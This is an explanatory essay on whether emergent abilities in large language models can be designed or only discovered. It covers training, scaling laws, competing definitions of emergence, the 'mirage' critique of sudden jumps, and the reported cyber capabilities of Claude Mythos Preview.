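# Can emergent behaviour in large language models be designed, or only discovered by trial and error?

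## What emergence means, and what engineers choose when they train a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It can write an essay, answer a question or produce working code by picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and repeating. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

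A programmer who wants ordinary software to add two numbers writes the steps of addition, but the engineers of a language model write no such steps, and no rules of grammar either. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". Researchers call such behaviour emergent, a word they took from the study of complex systems and now use in several conflicting senses. How much of this behaviour people could design depends first on what they control during training.

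### From random numbers to a chatbot

Engineers choose the network's layout. Today this is nearly always a transformer, whose attention layers let each position in a text use information from the positions before it. The engineers then set the parameters to random values, so the network outputs gibberish at first.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes how developers prepare training data. They gather up to trillions of tokens, largely from the web, strip out menus and boilerplate, delete duplicates and try to screen out hate speech. The filters sometimes discard legitimate text in dialects such as African American English.

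In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is large if the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Backpropagation, a procedure from calculus, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the penalty, and the program adjusts each parameter in that direction. This adjustment is called a gradient update. The program then adds the actual token to the text, whatever the model predicted, and repeats the process for the next one. Pretraining a large commercial model can take months.

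Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. Engineers then shape it further in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers or worked solutions in mathematics. Preference tuning usually follows. In its best-known form, people compare the model's answers, engineers train a second network to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. Some developers use a stronger AI model as the judge. At every stage, engineers supply text, examples or scores, and the algorithm uses them to adjust the model's parameters.

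### What engineers set, and what they do not

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built in 2022, is old by now, but its makers published their settings in more detail than most commercial developers do. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, give these:

| Choice | Setting for Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and 70 billion parameters |
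| Objective | Predict the next token |
| Data mix | 45% from a large web collection, 30% books, 10% from a second web collection, 10% news, 4% code, 1% Wikipedia |
| Amount of data | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) | AdamW |
| Peak learning rate (the size of the changes) | 0.0001 |
| Batch size (text per update) | 1.5 million tokens, rising to 3 million midway |

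None of these settings concerns politics or mathematics. DeepMind learned by testing that Chinchilla correctly answered 91.2% of exam questions on high-school government and politics, and 31.9% of those on high-school mathematics, where guessing would yield 25%. Engineers can influence such scores, for instance by adding mathematical text to the training data, but they cannot set them directly. Nor did anyone choose the values of the model's 70 billion parameters, or the computations those values jointly carry out. In post-training, engineers also choose a reward, which grades the network's outputs but does not specify how the network produces them.

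### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

How well a model will predict text is one result of training that engineers can estimate beforehand with some success. The penalty described above, called the cross-entropy loss, measures this. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

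If a text has three tokens and the model gave the true ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here exactly 4, which is the perplexity of a model that spreads its probability evenly over four candidates at each step. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of the test text.

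To find out how loss depends on size and data, they trained models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would cut the middle term by about a fifth, doubling the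 data would cut the last term by a little less, and neither would change E.

A training run needs computing power of roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. An influential 2020 study had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data as the budget grows. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, so the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on.

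The formula's three-part shape has a theoretical justification, but its numbers come from measurement. Theory would have given poor estimates of them, since results for simpler cases suggested exponents near one half, well above the fitted ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the fitted law's predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in computing power widens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for the law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings such as the learning rate at each size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Even the most predictable quantity in the field therefore takes a great deal of trial and error to predict.

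A model's loss is also different from its abilities. Lourie and colleagues build on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity end up with the same capabilities, but they add that these capabilities may be hard to predict. There is a separate dispute over whether scaling laws extend to particular tasks.

### Several meanings of one word

The idea behind emergence is older than language models. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972), a physicist at Bell Laboratories, accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that understanding them takes new research. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it. Anderson expected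 that scientists could often explain a known phenomenon in terms of its parts, but that predicting a phenomenon from its parts would be nearly impossible.

Much of this applies to language models. Someone can have every parameter of a model and every line of its training code and still not know what the model will do. One difference is that engineers can change the data and retrain the model, while physicists cannot change the laws of nature and run the universe again.

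*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the idea for a system of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state), "but only by simulation", that is, by working through the steps.

Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. The R pentomino is a pattern of five live cells. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run the game. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Such cases involve no mystery, unlike strong emergence, where the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. Bedau found that notion "uncomfortably like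 magic", and it isn't needed to explain neural networks.

Some philosophers object that the need to simulate is a fact about what people can know, not about the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes this objection and answers it with a metaphysical reading. Bedau answered that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

A training run resembles Bedau's cases because the only general method anyone has for learning what it will produce is to run it. The strict definition also requires that no shortcut exist, and nobody has shown that for training. The scaling law is a partial shortcut, since it predicts a single number. Similarly, in the Game of Life, one can run many random grids, measure how often a glider (a small travelling pattern) appears soon after the start, and state that frequency as a law. People find such laws by watching many runs,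 without deriving them from the rule.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, gave the word a narrower meaning, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. CSET points out that this definition leaves out two conditions they clearly intended, that the ability appears suddenly and that projections from smaller models would have missed it. Their usage is now the most common in the research literature. It fits poorly with the older meaning, under which CSET counts every ability of a neural network as emergent, including those that improve slowly and predictably.

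Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a jump in test scores, however surprising, is not what complexity science means by emergence. Their minimum requirement is coarse-graining: a handful of large-scale variables must suffice to predict the system without its microscopic details. Fluid dynamics meets this test, since an engineer can work with pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules. Suddenness is not required. Beyond that minimum they name five signs, at least some of which should be present:

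- a new organisation that arises as the system grows
- a phase transition, like water freezing
- compressed internal representations that the system makes use of
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of what one task taught to solve others

For a language model, the evidence would have to come from inside the network. One of their candidates is a small transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. Even this evidence is incomplete, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

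Krakauer and colleagues apply a stricter test for emergence to language models than to water. Water molecules are alike and follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each of a model's parameters to fit an enormous body of human writing, so an impressive ability may come more from the writing than from any reorganisation of the network. An abrupt rise in ability is also weak evidence of emergence, because an unfinished program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last loop.

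That point seems right. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the stricter criterion and report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested against it. The point does less to settle whether emergent behaviour can be designed. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because their designers intended the behaviour. The aim of pretraining was to predict the next token, and a model could learn addition without anyone aiming for it. The dispute is over whether training then counts as designing that ability.

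They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. Emergent capability is success at a task together with the new internal representations behind it. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few compact concepts that carry over by analogy, as the inverse-square law carries over from gravity to electrostatics and sound. A calculator has many capabilities, but all of them were engineered, and it cannot turn one into another. In 2025 they judged that language models show emergent capability at best. High scores alone would not refute this judgment, because their standard is whether a model solves problems with few concepts, and they expect many of these capabilities to exceed human ones.

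Two plainer terms are enough for most questions about design. Emergent behaviour is anything a trained model does that nobody wrote into it and that is hard to derive from its parts. Emergent ability is the narrower term, used by Wei and colleagues for an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

### Specifying, targeting, forecasting and discovering

The question of whether people can design emergent behaviour combines four questions. Can they specify a behaviour by writing down the mechanism that produces it, as in ordinary programming? Can they target it by choosing it in advance and searching for data, rewards or an architecture that will produce it? Can they forecast what a model will do, and when, before the behaviour appears? Or can they only discover it by training a model and testing it? The answers can differ for the same skill, such as addition.

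People can specify a model's behaviour by writing its weights by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. In the contest's records, the smallest entry with hand-written weights has 10 parameters and makes no errors on the test. Papailiopoulos calls such entries constructive proofs that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would produce the solution. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that, in a single eight-minute run, produced a 5-parameter transformer that passed all 10,010 test sums. In that transformer, one attention layer uses a repeating position code, a small gate handles the carry, and the model's earlier output passes the carry from digit to digit.

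Specification works here because the algorithm for addition is known. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write the weights of transformers directly in code and forbade all training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including addition, sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with the strongest agent reached 100%. Language was another matter. The best model for telling positive from negative reviews relied on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation, and on recognising paraphrases the agent's models did worse than always giving the commonest answer. Nobody knows a complete algorithm for those tasks. (The agent was itself a trained language model, so its skill at writing weights is not something anyone specified.)

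People can also target addition by training a small transformer on sums and adjusting its design and training until it works. The smallest trained entry in Papailiopoulos's contest has 62 parameters and likewise makes no errors. Reaching that size took many attempts. Several contestants found that accuracy changed sharply at around 800 parameters, and later entrants got far below that number by sharing weights between parts of the network and changing the order and mix of the training sums.

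Even when a model learns the task its engineers chose, researchers still have to discover how it performs that task. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyses a trained one-layer model and finds that it handles the digits in parallel streams, with different procedures for different positions. Its trainers had aimed for correct sums but had not specified any of these procedures. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers learn addition in a way that depends on their training data and does not resemble how people learn it.

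Forecasting was less successful, at least for general-purpose models that nobody had trained specifically to add. Krakauer and colleagues recount that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A straight line through the first two scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, would have put the third at roughly 30%. Researchers later showed that accuracy on the individual digits had risen smoothly, and that one could have calculated the jump from it. But CSET notes that they devised that measure only after they had seen the jump.

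## The view that abilities are discovered, not designed

Many people who build language models hold that they learn what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." It is generally agreed that nobody specifies a large model's abilities by writing its parameters. The view also holds that developers mostly do not target those abilities and cannot forecast which ones a new model will have. The evidence for this is largely a series of surprises, and one of the first was the jump in performance on three-digit addition.

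### GPT-3 and in-context learning

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, compares three early OpenAI models. The original GPT, from 2018, could label simple texts but generally could not write coherently. GPT-2, a year later, wrote reasonably good prose and could follow a few simple instructions. GPT-3, from 2020, was useful for a wide range of language tasks. The three designs hardly differ. Training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computing power as training the first GPT, along with more data and more parameters, and Bowman attributes the differences between the models to this growth. If nearly the same design produced such different abilities at different sizes, the design alone did not determine what the models could do.

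GPT-3's best-known new ability was in-context learning, also called few-shot learning. A user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word. The model then gives the French for the fourth, without any change to its parameters. Nobody had added a separate training objective for learning from examples. According to Bowman, OpenAI appears to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training the model. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, was discovered several months after the public started using GPT-3.

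The first of these discoveries was less surprising than it sounds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) mentions that researchers had been prompting language models to do tasks since 2018, so OpenAI had reason to look for the ability in GPT-3. It still had to train the model to find out how strong the ability was and which tasks it covered. Chain-of-thought reasoning is a clearer case of discovery, because people found it in a product that was already on the market.

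Bowman and Wei et al. both draw on a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, which described the general pattern. Loss falls along a smooth curve that engineers can extrapolate, but performance on some tasks follows no such curve. A developer can therefore know that the next model will predict text better without knowing what new abilities it will have. Bowman adds that the predictable improvement attracts investment, because a team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that the result will be worth having. This gives companies good reason to build the larger model before anyone knows what it will do.

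### The catalogue of Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues collected such cases from published test results for five families of models (OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla). Each family is one design built at several sizes. For each task, they plotted the score against the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. They counted an ability as emergent if the smaller models scored about as well as random guessing and the larger ones scored well above it. Abilities emerged at different scales, as three of their cases show.

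| Task | Model that first beat chance | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

On the last of these, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design, and increasing its size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters was enough to raise the score well above chance. This is only one case, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers know which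 of their choices produce which abilities.

Wei and colleagues also argue that nobody is likely to know the full range of what a model can do, because pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks that people later pose in prompts. Testing shows only the abilities someone thought to test for.

Wei and colleagues claim only that one cannot predict the abilities in their catalogue "by simply extrapolating" from smaller models, though readers often draw a broader conclusion. Some other method might still predict them. They also picked their tasks because the scores had jumped, so the list does not show how common jumps are. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss was already improving at model sizes where the test score had not moved, and critics later built on this finding.

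The table shows the scales at which abilities appeared when nobody was aiming for them, but these thresholds also vary with the model and its training. On the same arithmetic test, LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and GPT-3 needed 13 billion. Chinchilla beat chance on the exam questions with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same computing power. Wei and colleagues expect that better data could bring out an ability at a smaller scale, and say that no threshold is a fixed property of the ability. Training directly for an ability can lower its threshold greatly. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers from prompts alone, but when researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to write out the intermediate steps, the technique began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters.

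### Bowman's mystery box

Bowman argues that a model's loss correlates with how useful it is on average over many tasks, but that it is largely impossible to predict from loss when a model will acquire a particular skill. A model can consistently fail at a task that a version five or ten times larger, trained by the same method, does well. Among 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that many researchers contributed to, some scores rise gradually with scale and others rise abruptly, stay level, get worse or go up and down. Bowman concludes that a laboratory that pays for a larger model than anyone has built before is "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting some valuable new abilities, but it can predict little about which ones, or about what it will have to do before it can release them responsibly.

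On this account, developers have little influence over which abilities a model will have when they commit to training it, and Bowman doubts that they can fully control the model afterwards. They can prompt it, fine-tune it on good examples or use reinforcement learning, but none of these guarantees that it will behave well in every situation. This doubt about control concerns how a model uses its abilities, not whether anyone chose them. A developer might succeed in teaching a model to write code and still be unable to guarantee that it never writes harmful code.

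Bowman presented these views as reasonably widespread among the people developing the models, most of whom work at private companies. Many academics disagreed. In a 2022 survey he cites, 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that solving some important problems would require strong structure designed by experts, such as a built-in grammar. Models have since improved without a built-in grammar, which is mostly evidence against that view.

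The mystery-box comparison is imperfect because a developer chooses the training text, while a buyer has no say in what goes into the box. Bowman's evidence also comes from a period when companies were mainly scaling up one training method. Since then they have put a great deal of work into post-training on chosen tasks, and the argument needs to be made again for models built that way.

### Creating an ability and then eliciting it

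OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this argument again in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that from a distance modern AI looks like earlier software, with many techniques that each target a specific capability. But he writes that these techniques are "mostly harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He describes this process as far simpler but also harder to interpret. On this view, pretraining creates the abilities and later methods mostly elicit them.

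A result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shows that prediction and compression are equivalent. An ideal code stores a token to which the model gave probability p in −log₂ p bits. A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 therefore takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A model that gave these tokens higher probabilities would need fewer bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. This gives some reason to expect abilities to come from prediction alone. For instance, a program that can add can compress a long list of correct sums the most. But this argument doesn't establish which regularities a network will learn first, or how low its loss must fall before it can add.

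The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed to that gap. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his reply, which says that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A single good forecast would refute this sweeping claim, but Pachocki's measure does lack a table, drawn up in advance, that converts perplexity into abilities.

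Pachocki's word "mostly" is open to challenge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to him twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, reads OpenAI's published figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

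In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that roughly half the improvement in models with publicly available weights came from something other than better text prediction. He measured ability with a general index that combines many benchmarks. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, meaning they predicted text equally well, index scores rose over time about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov does not know whether this holds for the leading closed models.

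These figures do not rule out "mostly harnessing", though it looks too strong if half of recent progress happened outside pretraining. A model can score higher at the same perplexity because later training taught it something new, or because that training got more out of what the base model could already do. Pachocki's view requires the second explanation. The difference matters for design because developers choose the tasks they use in reinforcement learning. If those tasks create abilities, developers are targeting abilities with some success. Otherwise, they are choosing among abilities that pretraining happened to produce.

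### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent example of an unplanned ability is the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. Anthropic wrote on its security research blog that it had not explicitly trained the model for this skill, and called it "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes new models for dangers, similarly called the model "extremely autonomous" and compared its skills with those of an advanced security researcher.

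Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. In testing, the company found a "striking leap" in cyber abilities, including finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first outside measurements of the leap. The institute, a British government body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In its capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate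 network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the scores may understate the model's ability, since they were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later. It finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it finished a second one that no model had completed before.

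Anthropic's researchers concentrated on exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, admit that when the company announced the model, no public benchmark of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure it. Two new benchmarks appeared within weeks. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and gives credit for 16 milestones on the way to running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software, and allows two hours for each.

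A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, shows the size of the change. The hacking scores come from the institute and from Cheng and colleagues. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an article by the security vendor Adaptive Security, gives the scores for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and the 2026 United States mathematical olympiad.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
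|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack: average steps completed, of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network attack: attempts finished, of 10 | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run any code, of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: intended flaws exploited, of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| SWE-bench | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Mathematical olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% |

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

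Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws in the first place. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

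### How unplanned was the hacking?

The phrase "not explicitly trained" still allows for a lot of relevant training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, restated it more strongly, saying that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's published outline of the training lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but no tasks. The web contains many descriptions of security flaws and exploits, so the model was almost certainly trained on some. Outsiders also cannot check which tasks the company used in reinforcement learning, and a company has an obvious interest in not appearing to have built a hacking tool on purpose.

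The scores still fit Anthropic's account fairly well. The same model's olympiad result rose by 55 percentage points, and training on computer security is an unlikely way to get better at mathematical proofs. The model seems to have improved generally, including at hacking.

Copying from the web does not fully explain these abilities either. For one V8 flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of ExploitBench, says that nothing public described the technique it used. Lee had once discussed the same technique privately with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

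But coding was a target, and writing an exploit is a kind of coding. A programmer repairing a flaw has to work out what the faulty code does with unusual inputs, and so does an attacker. Anthropic says the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. In a passage of its announcement reproduced in Ludditus' *The Claude Apocalypse has been averted*, it links the security skill to "a level of coding capability" that AI models had reached. Anyone who set out to build a model that could program expertly for hours unsupervised should have expected it to get better at hacking too.

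People did expect it, which is why they built the tests. The British institute had been making its challenges harder for three years. In 2025 Anthropic had published a test that counts the simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In the first results, the sum had doubled every 1.1 months. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it has since doubled every 0.7 months.

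The size and timing were harder to foresee. On SWE-bench the failure rate fell by about two thirds, from 19.2% to 6.1%, while the number of ExploitGym flaws that the model could exploit rose tenfold. Nobody could have predicted the second change from the first. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that developers who aim at a broad skill also get related skills they did not choose, and that they learn how strong those skills are only by testing. It does little to support the view that abilities emerge regardless of what developers aim for.

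How sudden the change looks also depends partly on the measure. The share of attacks on the simulated network that were finished rose from zero to three in ten, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22. Someone following the steps would have seen that Opus 4.6 was already halfway through.

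## The view that sudden abilities are predictable when measured differently

The contrast between counting finished attacks and counting completed steps is one case of a general argument. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many jumps like those in Wei and colleagues' catalogue come from how researchers score the answers. On their account, the models improve steadily, but a harsh test hides the improvement until it is nearly complete. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024).

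The jumps in the catalogue were both sudden and hard to predict. Scoring an ability differently can make its jump look gradual without making the ability easier to predict, and most of the objections to the Stanford paper are based on this distinction.

### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

The argument starts from the scaling law. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p that a model gives to the correct token rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

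| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance of getting all ten right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the model's five mistakes but adds less than 11 points to the all-or-nothing score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only another one and a half mistakes but adds 49 points. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near one within a short period.

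Real mistakes are not independent. For example, a missed carry in addition can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the formula because its curves resemble the published ones.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the model makes only one choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option more probability than any other, and 0 if it doesn't. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 48% to 52% goes from a score of 0 to a score of 1. Its Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from 0.27 to 0.23.

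Small tests and a shortage of models to plot also exaggerate the jump. A test with 100 questions cannot register a score between 0 and 1%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero and look incapable. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had four sizes, with nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Rescoring, surveying and inducing the jumps

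Schaeffer and colleagues first asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When only exact answers counted, accuracy jumped suddenly with model size for results of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions to measure accuracy more finely, and found that every model did better than chance even on exact answers. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula implies. This is their best evidence, because only the scoring and the number of questions changed.

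Their second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, the source of many of the reported jumps. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade described above. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. In a more direct check, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

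In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, with an error that shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild images appeared abruptly. They got the same effect by giving a transformer credit only when it classified every handwritten character in a group correctly.

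The vision experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The conference version changed this to "possibly responsible for some". Both versions allow that language models may still have emergent abilities.

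Public accounts were less careful. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". CSET reports that the US House science committee described Wei and colleagues' paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

A month before the preprint, OpenAI published that period's strongest practical case for predictability, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Extensive tuning is not feasible in a training run as large as GPT-4's, so the company wanted methods that behaved the same way at every size. The report describes two forecasts about GPT-4 based on much smaller models.

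The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

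The second forecast was about a practical task, writing code. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in training compute, and it extrapolated to GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished.

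Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic suggests why taking a logarithm would help. If a program of L tokens works with probability p^L, then −ln(p^L) is L times the loss per token, so a measure built this way should fall as smoothly as the loss does.

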